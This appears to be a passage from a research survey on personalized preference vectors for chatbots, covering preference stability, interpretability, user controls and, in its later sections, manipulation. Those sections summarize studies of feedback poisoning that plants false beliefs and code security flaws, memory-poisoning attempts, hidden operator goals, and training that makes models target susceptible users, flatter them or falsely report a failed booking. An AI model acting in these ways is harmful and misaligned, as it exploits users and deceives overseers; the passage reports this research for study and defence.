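Chen, Zheng and Zhu found a similar split in PRISM's chatbot ratings, where participants' stated priorities matched general impressions of a model better than the details of its answers. Participants who said a quality was important gave higher ratings to models that other people considered strong in that quality, but they did not consistently give more weight to the text features meant to measure it, such as numbers and names as a sign of factual content.

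People also differed consistently in how they weighted some of those details. On a standardized scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, all else being equal. But for most features, one person's weights varied between conversations at least as much as average weights varied between people.

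That makes personal weights very hard to estimate. When the researchers split each participant's conversations in half and estimated the weights separately for each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. Simulations in which people had stable differences of the estimated size also gave correlations below 0.05, so a median of six conversations per participant is too few to detect stable tastes, even if they exist.

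### Change over time

Stated preferences seem to last. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after almost two years, during which the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. When participants were shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. About 47% edited the text, mostly in small ways. These results probably overstate stability, since approving an old statement is easier than writing the same one again.

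The experiment also tested old preference vectors. Kirk and colleagues had used P-RLHF to train a model with a vector for each participant, computed from the 2023 ratings. Participants then compared its responses with those of three other models without knowing which model had written which response.

| Model | Share of first responses chosen as best |
|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM, with personal vectors | 31.8% |
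| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings together | 28.5% |
| Original Llama model | 22.0% |
| Llama with personal information in the prompt | 17.7% |

After full conversations, participants rated the model with personal vectors only 1.5 points out of 100 above the one trained on pooled ratings. The vectors may have gone out of date, or they may have contained little personal information to begin with, as other tests on PRISM suggest. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

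Changed answers are weak evidence of drift because people are inconsistent even when their tastes stay the same. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) notes that researchers usually ask moral questions only once, which is reasonable only if people would give the same answers later. Someone who always has a 73% chance of picking A over B will give different answers 39% of the time when asked twice (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). This inconsistency doesn't depend on the time between answers, whereas drift should make answers differ more as that time grows.

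*WASP* (2026) found that pattern in people's writing. Two product reviews by the same person had an average similarity of 0.488 when they were less than a week apart and 0.469 when they were between a week and a month apart. A language model also predicted a person's later texts better when given their most recent texts than when given their oldest, for both reviews and research abstracts. These differences were small, and they may partly arise because people buy different products or move to new research topics while their preferences stay the same.

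A model can track gradual changes in preference by giving recent choices more weight, though it then has less evidence for estimating the vector. Sudden changes are harder to track. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests models on conversations in which an event implies a new preference before the user states it. For example, someone who mentions having just become a parent may now want much shorter answers, but a vector computed from past choices won't change until that person makes new ones.

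## Reading and correcting the vector

If people knew which number in their preference vector to edit, they could correct the vector as soon as their tastes changed instead of waiting for new choices to update it. With most methods they can't know, because the individual numbers have no fixed meaning. A vector can predict someone's choices well even if none of its numbers represents a taste the person would recognize.

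### Why a single number has no fixed meaning

In the earlier example, two basis functions measure brevity and warmth. Answer A scores (2, 0) and answer B scores (0, 1). A person with weights (0.8, 0.2) values A at 1.6 and B at 0.2.

Another training run might learn the sum of these two functions and their difference, brevity minus warmth. A would then score (2, 2) and B would score (1, −1). With weights of (0.5, 0.3), the person still values A at 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6 and B at 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The weights of the second person in that example, who dislikes brevity and likes warmth, change from (−0.5, 1) to (0.25, −0.75). The first weight goes from negative to positive, but every prediction stays the same. A slider attached to that weight would change brevity and warmth together.

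The same is true of any invertible matrix R, meaning any linear transformation that another matrix can undo:

$$w \cdot \phi = (R^{-\top} w) \cdot (R\phi)$$

Both versions give every answer the same score, so no amount of choice data can show which is right. Comparisons between people's vectors can also mislead. If a training run multiplies the brevity function by ten, everyone's brevity weight shrinks to a tenth, and the cosine between the two people's weights rises from −0.22 to 0.91. The two people then look very similar, although they still disagree about A and B.

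Shenfeld and colleagues point out this ambiguity in PReF and add a penalty on large weights, partly to limit such changes of scale. But rotating everyone's weights doesn't change their lengths, so the penalty is the same for every rotation. Encoders such as those in VPL and *VISTA* have the same problem, because the network that receives the vector can learn to compensate for a transformation of it.

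The person's complete reward function, however, stays the same under these transformations. In Reward Basis Decomposition, each basis function is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in an answer's embedding. Multiplying the functions by a person's weights and adding them up therefore gives a single direction in the embedding space. This direction doesn't depend on which basis training found, so Eldagla and colleagues interpret only these complete directions, one for each person and one for the population.

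Constraints can give the separate axes more meaning. LoRe requires weights to be non-negative and sum to one, which rules out most transformations but not all. Suppose everyone's weight on the first of two functions lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Training could replace the functions with two blends, one 70% the first function and 30% the second, the other the reverse. The weights would then run from 0 to 1, and someone whose first weight was 0.7 would seem to have only one taste because that weight would become 1.

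Eldagla and colleagues suggest finding the main directions in which people's rewards differ from the shared reward, then applying varimax, a rotation that concentrates each axis on a few entries. The resulting axes don't depend on the arbitrary basis, but someone still has to interpret them. Developers can avoid that step by choosing named functions in advance.

### Comparing a direction with named concepts

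Suppose a program displays the label "likes warm answers" beside a number. The label fits if the number tracks warmth in the text. The number is predictive if it helps forecast what the person will choose or how the chatbot will answer. A control attached to the number works if moving it makes the chatbot's answers warmer. Success on one of these tests doesn't guarantee success on the others.

One way to label a direction is to compare it with the directions of known concepts. Eldagla and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 550 pairs of responses, with each pair differing in one of eleven concepts, such as confidence or formatting. They took the difference between the average embeddings of the two sides as the concept's direction, as with a persona vector, and computed its cosine with the population's direction on Community Alignment. They did not interpret real people's individual directions,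 which had not improved predictions.

The population's direction had a cosine of 0.077 with confidence, 0.065 with helpfulness and 0.062 with fluency. These cosines, and those for four other concepts, were small but larger than chance would explain, based on a comparison with 10,000 random directions. Confidence accounts for about 0.6% of the direction's squared length (0.077 squared). Some of the similarity came from the existing reward model that supplied the embeddings. After the researchers removed the part of the direction shared with that model's scoring rule, only five concepts had cosines larger than chance would explain.

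The concepts overlapped. The directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine similarity of 0.98, so a direction that matched one label would match the other almost equally well. By one measure, the eleven directions were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones.

They also depended on who wrote the examples. Eldagla and colleagues gave identical instructions for six concepts to two language models and compared the results:

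| Concept | Cosine between the two models' directions |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
| Repetition | −0.25 |

The mean cosine between directions computed from the two models' examples was 0.67. Random variation can't explain the gap, because directions computed from separate halves of one model's examples had cosines of at least 0.85. For repetition, the cosine was negative, although both sets of examples looked correct. The same population could therefore seem to like or dislike repetition depending on which model's examples were used. Eldagla and colleagues recommend averaging over several models, or at least reporting which model wrote the text.

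A cosine is also a poor guide to how a direction ranks answers. When the researchers split 941 people into two halves and fitted a direction to each, the directions had a cosine of only 0.37, but their scores had a correlation of 0.92. This can happen because embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the first of two features varies a hundred times as widely as the second. The directions (1, 10) and (1, −10) have a cosine of −0.98, yet their scores have a correlation of 0.98, because the first feature accounts for most of the variation in both. A small cosine with "confidence" therefore doesn't prove that confidence has little effect on the scores.

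Accurate predictions don't guarantee a recognizable direction either. In tests on simulated users, whose true directions the researchers knew, about half of the fitted directions were closer to another user's true direction than to their own user's.

### Letting the data suggest the features

A list of concepts can only reveal what its compilers thought to include. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each embedding e from a few of them:

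$$e \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad \text{with most } z_j = 0$$

Here d_j is a direction in the dictionary, z_j is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. The limit on active features helps with the rotation problem, because mixing two features would usually require more nonzero entries to describe the same text.

Eldagla and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, of which 256 were active at a time. They listed the 50 features most closely related to the population's direction and the 50 most closely related to the existing reward model's direction. The lists shared one feature on PRISM and two on Community Alignment, although the two directions' scores were clearly correlated on both datasets.

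The features have no names at first, so *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses GPT-4o to describe each one from the texts that activate it. It then sorts the features by whether they are associated with answers people prefer or reject. One feature's label, about privacy, respect and responsible communication, is broad enough to cover several different tastes.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, test their labels more strictly. They train a small sparse autoencoder on the difference between two answers' embeddings, with 32 features and about four active per pair. A language model writes a label for each feature after seeing five pairs in which the feature is strong. They then test whether the label fits the feature. A second model, given only the label, judges which answer in each of 300 new pairs shows more of the feature, and they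 keep the label only if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature's actual values.

They used the features to predict people's choices in seven datasets and measured success by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random pair in which the first answer won than to a random pair in which it lost. Guessing gives 0.5. The readable features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model, so they captured about two thirds of its improvement over guessing. They kept 84% of the improvement possible with the original embeddings, so most of the gap to the reward model came from the embeddings rather than from making the features readable.

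The labels also partly matched the reasons people gave. Some participants in Community Alignment had explained their choices, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four random inactive features.

A label can predict people's choices but still suggest the wrong reason for them. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability won far less often. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those questions. Hostility to environmentalism was a less likely explanation, since 75% of the participants described themselves as politically center or left. Someone who saw "dislikes sustainability" in their profile might reasonably object, even if the label predicted their past choices.

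Readable features also let developers personalize some tastes without personalizing others. People differed most on whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues fitted a personal weight for this feature, using up to 16 of each person's conversations, and improved AUC by as much as 1.1%. The gain was small, but Eldagla and colleagues found none on the same dataset when they fitted eight weights per person. One weight is easier to estimate than eight, and Movva and colleagues used general text embeddings, which may retain stylistic details that a reward model's embeddings discard.

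### Starting with named attributes

*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) starts with 19 named attributes, which include humor, politeness, verbosity and ten basic values such as tradition and security. A large language model rewrites Reddit comments at five levels of each attribute, and a small model learns to tell the levels apart. Another model then predicts which of two comments received more votes and computes how much weight to give each attribute. The weights describe 45 Reddit communities rather than individual users.

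Adding the attributes raised average accuracy from 83.7% to 84.9%, so making the vector readable seems to improve accuracy slightly. But the 19 weights summarize only part of the calculation, because the model also uses the full text of the comment and each attribute contributes a long list of internal numbers instead of one score. The weights are also never negative, so a large weight on sarcasm shows that sarcasm matters to a community but not whether its members like it.

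Li and colleagues checked some weights against people's ratings and text length. In a history forum where the model gave verbosity a large weight, longer comments tended to receive more votes, but the correlation was only 0.12. In a forum for animated images, where verbosity had little weight, it was −0.06. The pattern supports the labels but doesn't show that verbosity explains many of the votes. Li and colleagues also warn against treating the attributes as objective truths.

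In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) restrict a person's vector to one weight for each of about ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth for films. A language model suggests reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condenses those reasons into the dimensions. It also compares options on each dimension, and a regression finds the direction in the embedding space that best reproduces that dimension's scores.

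They tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. After 20 choices per person, the named dimensions predicted choices better than the same number of random directions, by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 points for films. The named dimensions also did at least as well as the same number of unnamed directions from principal component analysis, so making the dimensions readable did not measurably worsen predictions in these tests.

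Chatbot answers may be harder to describe this way. Fifteen named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between answers, about a seventh of what the best fifteen directions could. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test those dimensions with people.

### Value profiles in words

A text profile avoids unnamed coordinates altogether. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, have a language model read some of a person's ratings and describe the values behind them. A second model uses the description to predict the person's other ratings. They measure how much useful information the description keeps by comparing prediction errors:

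$$\text{share kept} = \frac{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{profile}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{examples}}}$$

L is the average error, measured with no personal information, with the profile, and with all the ratings the model used to write the profile. If these errors were 1.00, 0.85 and 0.80, the profile would reduce the error by 0.15 and the ratings would reduce it by 0.20, so the profile would keep 0.15/0.20 = 75% of the information in the ratings.

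On the four largest datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments, readable profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro kept over 70% of the information in the ratings that was useful for prediction. Profiles were more informative than demographic details except on political opinions, where party affiliation strongly predicts answers. The quality of the model writing the profiles also mattered, since profiles from two smaller models didn't significantly improve predictions of toxicity ratings. The results for chatbot preferences in PRISM were too noisy to support a firm conclusion.

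For toxicity and political opinions, assigning each person to one of eight shared profiles worked about as well as writing a profile for each person, and eight profiles are much easier to check than thousands. This worked less well for hate speech and moral judgments, where people's differences may not fall into so few groups.

### Correcting what the program inferred

Wojtowicz and colleagues also let people correct the inferences. After each choice, the program displayed three statements about what the choice implied, such as that the person loves emotionally deep films. One group could keep or remove each statement. Another could change its strength on a five-step scale from wanting to skip such films to loving them. The program averaged the feedback into a target vector θ̄ and estimated the person's weights θ by minimizing

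$$-\sum_t \ln P(\text{choice}_t \mid \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2$$

As in PReF, the first term fits the choices and the second penalizes large weights. The third term pulls the weights towards the person's corrections, and a larger μ gives the corrections more influence.

| Change in held-out accuracy from corrections | Moral dilemmas | Films |
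|---|---|---|
| Keeping or removing statements | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Choosing a strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Corrections helped most after only a few choices, when the program had little other evidence. The exception was keeping or removing statements about films, which made predictions slightly less accurate, though the difference could be due to chance. Yet participants in that group clearly preferred the corrected summary of their taste and rated its predictions as more accurate. People's approval of a profile is therefore weak evidence that it predicts what they will choose.

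### A dashboard for the chatbot's view of the user

The most detailed study of a user-facing dashboard concerns demographic traits instead of preference vectors. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on artificial conversations to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a Llama 2 chatbot. Linear probes are simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the activations. The dashboard displayed the probes' estimates during a chat, and when a user changed one, the system added a direction to the activations.

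Different probes were best at reading a trait and at changing it. One set was trained on activations recorded while the chatbot completed a sentence about the user's trait. These probes identified traits correctly 96% of the time on average, and steering with their directions produced the intended difference in 88% of test questions. A second set was trained on activations recorded while the chatbot prepared to answer the user's request. These identified traits correctly 94% of the time, but steering with them succeeded 98% of the time, as judged by GPT-4. Developers who want to both display a trait and control it may therefore need two directions for it.

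Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, used the system to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns, the dashboard was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, it was right 70% of the time for men and 59% for women.

A wrong label could still predict what the chatbot would do. The dashboard showed one man as female, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The label explained the suggestions, so he could see what to correct.

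The controls also exposed stereotypes. When a participant set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened his requested trip from ten days to eight. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Nearly half of the participants noticed biased answers. Participants strongly wanted to see the chatbot's estimates (6.1 out of 7) and to have the controls (6.0), though five were uncomfortable seeing its assumptions about them.

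### Sliders for preferences

*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward et al., 2025) tested three ways of using activation steering to adjust Google's Gemma 2 model to people's preferences. Fourteen people did four tasks, such as choosing a gift or a restaurant, each involving one preference, such as budget versus luxury. One version of the chatbot let people set the steering strength with a slider from −100 to 100. Another set it beforehand by asking them to choose between sample answers, and a third adjusted it according to what they said during the conversation. The comparison version had no steering, so participants had to type what they wanted.

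The researchers measured each answer's position by comparing it with Yelp reviews, such as those of cheap and expensive businesses. They then correlated these positions with the steering strength and with the preference each participant had stated before the task.

| Version | Correlation of answers with steering strength | Correlation of answers with stated preference |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | 0.54 | 0.46 |
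| Sample answers | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Learned from conversation | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Typing only | – | 0.11 |

The slider worked as a way to steer the model, and answers from that version matched people's stated preferences better than answers from the typing-only version. The version with sample answers had the best match, but its steering strength was almost unrelated to the answers, so the calibration probably doesn't explain the match. For one participant, the calibration set the strength to −75, strongly towards budget gifts, and the participant had to keep asking for more luxurious ones. Typing could therefore overcome a wrong setting. With only 14 people and several answers from each, all of these correlations are uncertain.

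Better matches did not clearly make people happier. Participants did not rate any of the steered versions significantly higher than typing for satisfaction, sense of control or likelihood of using it again, though they expected all three to remember their preferences better. Six liked the slider best, five the version that learned from conversation and three the one with sample answers. Some people who disliked the learning version complained that they couldn't control what it learned, and two participants wanted to edit what the chatbot had inferred about them.

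## How the vector can be manipulated

People who can shape their preference vector, through their choices or with a slider, can also misrepresent what they want. Whether that benefits them depends on who receives the answers the vector affects.

### Users who misreport

If the vector affects only the person's own answers, lying usually backfires. Someone who likes short answers but claims to like long ones will get long ones. A small exception is exaggeration, which can help when a method pulls uncertain estimates towards the population average. Suppose a person's true weight on brevity is 1, the average is 0, and the method moves every estimate halfway to the average. Reporting 1 honestly gives them a weight of 0.5, while reporting 2 gives them the correct weight of 1 and leaves nobody else worse off.

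The incentive to misreport is stronger when a developer pools people's answers to build one policy for everyone. Suppose five people say how detailed a chatbot should be, from 0 to 1, and the developer uses the mean. Four of them report 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, and the fifth wants 0.6. If the fifth person answers honestly, the mean is 0.44. Reporting 1 instead raises it to 0.52, which is closer to what that person wants.

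The median stays at 0.4 in both cases. In general, someone who wants more than the median can move it only by reporting a value below it, which makes the result worse for them.

This kind of lie can also manipulate a shared reward model trained on pooled comparisons, because the model ranks answers by Borda count, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. In the earlier example, 60% of people ranked the answers detailed, medium, concise, and the medium answer won with a Borda count of 0.7 to the detailed answer's 0.6. If more than a third of those people falsely ranked the medium answer last, its count would fall below 0.6 and the detailed answer would win.

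Preference vectors weaken but do not remove this incentive, because the basis functions and the starting weights still come from everyone's choices. Methods that give extra influence to people the model serves badly could reward someone for seeming hard to please.

### The price of honest reporting

Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies such rules for people whose rewards are weighted sums of known features, as in a factored reward.

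In one example, a system picks whichever of two answers has the higher total reward for two people. Answer A scores 0.5 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth, while answer B scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for warmth. The first person cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. If both report their preferences honestly, A has a total reward of 1 and B has 0.75, so the system picks A and each person gets 0.5. If the first person claims to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A's total falls to 0.5 and the system picks B. The first person then gets 0.75 and the second gets nothing.

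Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, one dishonest person can destroy almost all the benefit of an existing method. A strategyproof method, under which nobody gains by lying, prevents this, but in the worst case it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward for k people. That limit is 20% for five people and 1% for a hundred.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting. It implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Everyone else may want the opposite of what that one voter wants, and the two options may both be nearly worthless to everybody.

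The median avoids this problem in the earlier example because people there disagree along a single scale and each wants a result as close as possible to their own ideal. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the idea to several weights with an algorithm that estimates each person's weights, takes the median of each weight separately, and picks the policy with the best worst-case result given the uncertainty in the estimates. The algorithm requires a policy that can adjust every feature independently, which may be unrealistic if, for example, warmer answers also tend to be longer.

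If that condition holds, the most a person can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n is the number of comparisons per person. Collecting four times as many comparisons therefore halves the limit. The loss compared with the best policy is at most on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Adding people shrinks the first term but increases the second, so each person also has to answer more questions.

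Another option is for the system to pick a person at random for each question and give the answer that person would prefer. A person's report then matters only when they are picked, so honesty is their best strategy. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single model can match this lottery's average effect on each person, exactly or as closely as developers like.

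The lottery can do extremely badly when a few people care strongly about something and most others weakly prefer the opposite. But on four real datasets (kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and the chatbot choices in Community Alignment), it lost only a limited share of the best achievable benefit.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues also show that ordinary RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule if people's choices are perfectly consistent. Their result applies to a model that chooses between pairs of answers according to the fitted probabilities. The lie in the Borda example works on a policy that always gives the top-scoring answer, so the two results don't conflict.

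### False feedback from outsiders

An outsider can also try to change what a model learns. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who, like any other user, could only write prompts and rate the replies. They trained Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 ratings, 10% of which came from the attacker.

After training, the model picked a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of two-option questions, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so an ordinary quality check would not have revealed the attack.

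The number of planted ratings mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, probably because ordinary ratings are about other subjects and do not contradict the planted ones.

The effect was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. Even when half of 10,000 ratings came from the attacker, false claims appeared in only 16% of answers. Code was an exception, and 60% of the programs the model wrote contained a planted security flaw. The experiments used small open models, and commercial developers may have filters that would catch such ratings.

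An attacker can also target the reward model. *SAFER* (2025) reversed the labels on between 0.5% and 5% of comparisons. When the comparisons were chosen by their reward scores, raising the share from 0.5% to 5% lowered the reward model's safety score from about 90 to 78 and its score on ordinary chat from 89 to 58. A more selective choice of comparisons damaged safety while leaving chat largely intact. The analysis used to make that choice can also help developers find and remove bad labels.

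These attacks affect everyone who uses the model. An attack on one preference vector harms only one person but needs far less data. If someone picked the shorter answer in 16 of 20 pairs, as in Maria's case, the weight on length is −1.39. Twelve planted choices of longer answers would make the count 16 to 16 and bring the weight to 0. VPL and its swap-guided successor still performed well when researchers reversed a quarter of a user's choices, but those errors were random, while an attacker would make all the false choices favor the same outcome.

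### Planted memories

Companies are already trying to plant information in the memories that assistants keep about their users. In 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different attempts by 31 companies to make an assistant remember them as a trusted or preferred source. All were real businesses, and some offered health or financial advice. Microsoft did not count how many attempts succeeded, and reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time. It recommends that people check what their assistant remembers and delete entries they don't recognize. This works for memories stored as text, but few people would notice a changed number in a preference vector.

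Developers cannot simply block changes to the vector, because people change their minds. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) considers an assistant that knows a user likes detailed explanations and then reads a statement that the user wants short summaries without code. The user may have changed jobs, may want brevity only in meetings, or may have been sarcastic. The statement may also come from a document someone else wrote to mislead the assistant.

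Many systems judge such a statement by how recent the old preference is and where the new statement came from. Hossain and colleagues proved that any rule based only on these two clues satisfies

$$P(\text{accept a planted claim}) + P(\text{reject a genuine change}) \ge 1 - \delta$$

against the most capable attacker. Here δ measures how different planted and genuine statements look on the two clues, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. If δ is 0.2, a system that accepts only 10% of planted claims must reject at least 70% of genuine changes.

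Their own system also uses the history of the conversation. It can hold a doubtful claim back until more evidence arrives, or ask the user, which it does at most about once in twelve interactions. They compared it with simpler rules on 480 simulated conversations:

| Rule | Planted claims that changed answers | Genuine changes followed |
|---|---|---|
| Favor recent statements | 51.6% | 85.7% |
| Filter by source | 20.0% | 74.1% |
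| Hossain and colleagues | 11.5% | 83.5% |

When an attacker adapted to the system, the attack success rate rose from 11.5% to 24.7%, slightly worse than with filtering by source. In about half of the successful attacks, users had pasted the planted text into the conversation themselves, which made it look like their own words.

### Models that learn to target susceptible users

A model can also learn to exploit its users without anyone intending it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to get positive ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as a wish to use drugs. Most rated good advice highly, but a minority preferred encouragement to act on them. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage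 them and to behave properly with everyone else.

Suppose a good answer scores 0.5 with every user, while a harmful one scores 1 with 2% of users and 0 with the rest. A policy that gives everyone good answers averages 0.5, and one that gives everyone harmful answers averages 0.02. A policy that gives harmful answers only to the 2% and good answers to everyone else averages 0.51, so training favors telling the two groups apart.

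The gain depends on how well the policy recognizes susceptible users. A harmful answer produces an expected gain only if the person is more than 50% likely to be susceptible. Suppose a clue fits 90% of susceptible users and 10% of others. Because susceptible users are rare, someone who fits it has only a 16% chance of being susceptible. If the clue fits only 1% of others, the chance rises to 65%, which is enough for targeting to produce an expected gain. An accurate preference vector could provide such a clue before the person has typed anything.

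The susceptible simulated users had backgrounds that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but Williams and colleagues report that the result did not depend on this description. They expect the effect to be worse if developers train a separate model for each user.

Two remedies had limited success. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in a test where a booking tool failed, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that the booking had succeeded and instead steered people away from booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not change.

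The experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behavior. They therefore show what training can produce when such users exist, but not how common such users are.

Today's vectors may also contain little for a model to exploit. Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights did not improve predictions of real chatbot choices. Survey answers, however, are more revealing. *VISTA* found that the main direction in which its steering vectors differ corresponds to a readable axis of values. People's actual positions on that axis correlated at 0.73 with the positions of models steered to answer like them.

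### Operators with hidden goals

The company that deploys a chatbot can exploit customers more directly by giving the chatbot a hidden goal. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 540 everyday two-option decisions in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They first recorded which option each model recommended, then told the model to promote the other one. Unlike Williams and colleagues, they used instructions rather than training.

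In one case, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a hidden goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight budget as a reason.

Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the operator's option. To measure targeting, the researchers compared customers who mentioned a difficulty with otherwise identical customers who said the opposite. Among nine open models, the hidden goal increased how often the models used the customer's situation as a sales argument. This increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers with money trouble than for those without it, and 6.7 points larger for customers in distress than for those who were not. The models did not similarly target customers who said they knew little about the subject.

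The results varied greatly by model. The newest Gemini model had differences of about 20 points for both distress and money trouble, while GPT-6.1-sol promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies. Developers can therefore prevent much of this behavior.

A trained detector that saw only the customer's message and the reply could tell exploitative sales arguments from others with 83% accuracy. Telling whether the operator was responsible was much harder. When the model had instructions to hide its goal, detectors trained on openly stated goals did little better than chance.

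The customers in this study revealed their difficulties during the conversation. A stored vector could let an operator use this information even when the customer doesn't mention it, but it is less clear how much this would add to a model's influence. Jiang and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-4 was more persuasive in debates when it had personal information about its opponent, and another in which tailoring political messages added little. They also describe an experiment in which advisers with hidden objectives multiplied people's odds of choosing the worse option by five to eight, although people still rated the advisers as helpful.

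A model that often tries to manipulate people may not be good at it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Jiang et al., 2026) studied 10,101 participants in three countries as they made decisions about policy, finance and health. It found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how much it influenced them.

### Flattery and reinforced views

A vector can lead to bad answers even if nobody tampers with it. Suppose a person's vector gives a weight of 1 to agreement and 0.5 to accuracy. A false answer that supports their opinion scores 1, and a correct answer that contradicts it scores 0.5. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that they will pick the false answer 62% of the time. If that prediction is right, the vector represents their preferences accurately, and a policy that maximizes their reward will mislead them.

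Experiments with text profiles show a related effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured how often 14 models agreed with a user when they should not have. Adding a profile that matched the question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, from starting rates between 0.2% and 48%. The increase was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. Relevant conversation without a profile raised inappropriate agreement by only about two percentage points.

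*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement, with exceptions such as Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was bad at writing profiles. The paper argues that personalization does not have to mean mirroring. In a political discussion, for example, a chatbot can acknowledge the user's view and still introduce others.

*OP-Bench* (2026) distinguishes three forms of flattery in assistants with a memory: accepting false facts, confirming memories that the assistant does not have, and always taking the user's side in moral or social disputes. A preference vector could encourage the first and third if its basis functions reward agreement. The vector is less likely to cause the second because it contains no record of specific events.

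### Changing what people want

A system trained on ratings can raise them by giving better answers or by changing what people like. Suppose a chatbot writes good short answers but poor detailed ones. People who like brevity rate the short answers 0.9, and people who like detail rate the detailed ones 0.6. If months of short answers lead someone who likes detail to stop wanting it, their ratings rise from 0.6 to 0.9 although the chatbot has not improved. Their vector will record the new taste, and predictions based on it may even become more accurate.

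Williams and colleagues list people's changeable preferences among the weaknesses that such training can exploit, and they cite earlier work that found similar incentives in recommender systems. In their most relevant experiment, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who tried it had a good experience at first and rated the chatbot more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. The researchers call this setup unrealistic. The experiment also showed changes only in what users did and how they felt afterwards, not a lasting change in their preferences.

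The incentive to manipulate people's tastes should be stronger when training rewards a system for ratings far in the future, because tastes change slowly. But Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harm when they trained over conversations of up to ten steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

People's tastes can change without manipulation. Someone who learns to enjoy detailed explanations because they now understand the subject may be glad of the change. A preference vector cannot be used to tell such a change from manipulation, because it records what people choose but not how they came to want it.

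### Limits on what a vector may change

One response is to keep some decisions out of the vector's reach. Hossain and colleagues choose an answer y by

$$\max_y\; \alpha\, r_p(y) - \beta\, r_s(y) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad r_s(y) \le \tau$$

where r_p is how well the answer suits the person, r_s is its safety risk, and α and β set how much each counts. Nothing in the person's stored preferences can change the limit τ. If the limit is 0.3, an answer with a risk of 0.6 is ruled out however much the person would like it. In most of their simulated attacks, false memories that got into the system still did not lead to harmful answers.

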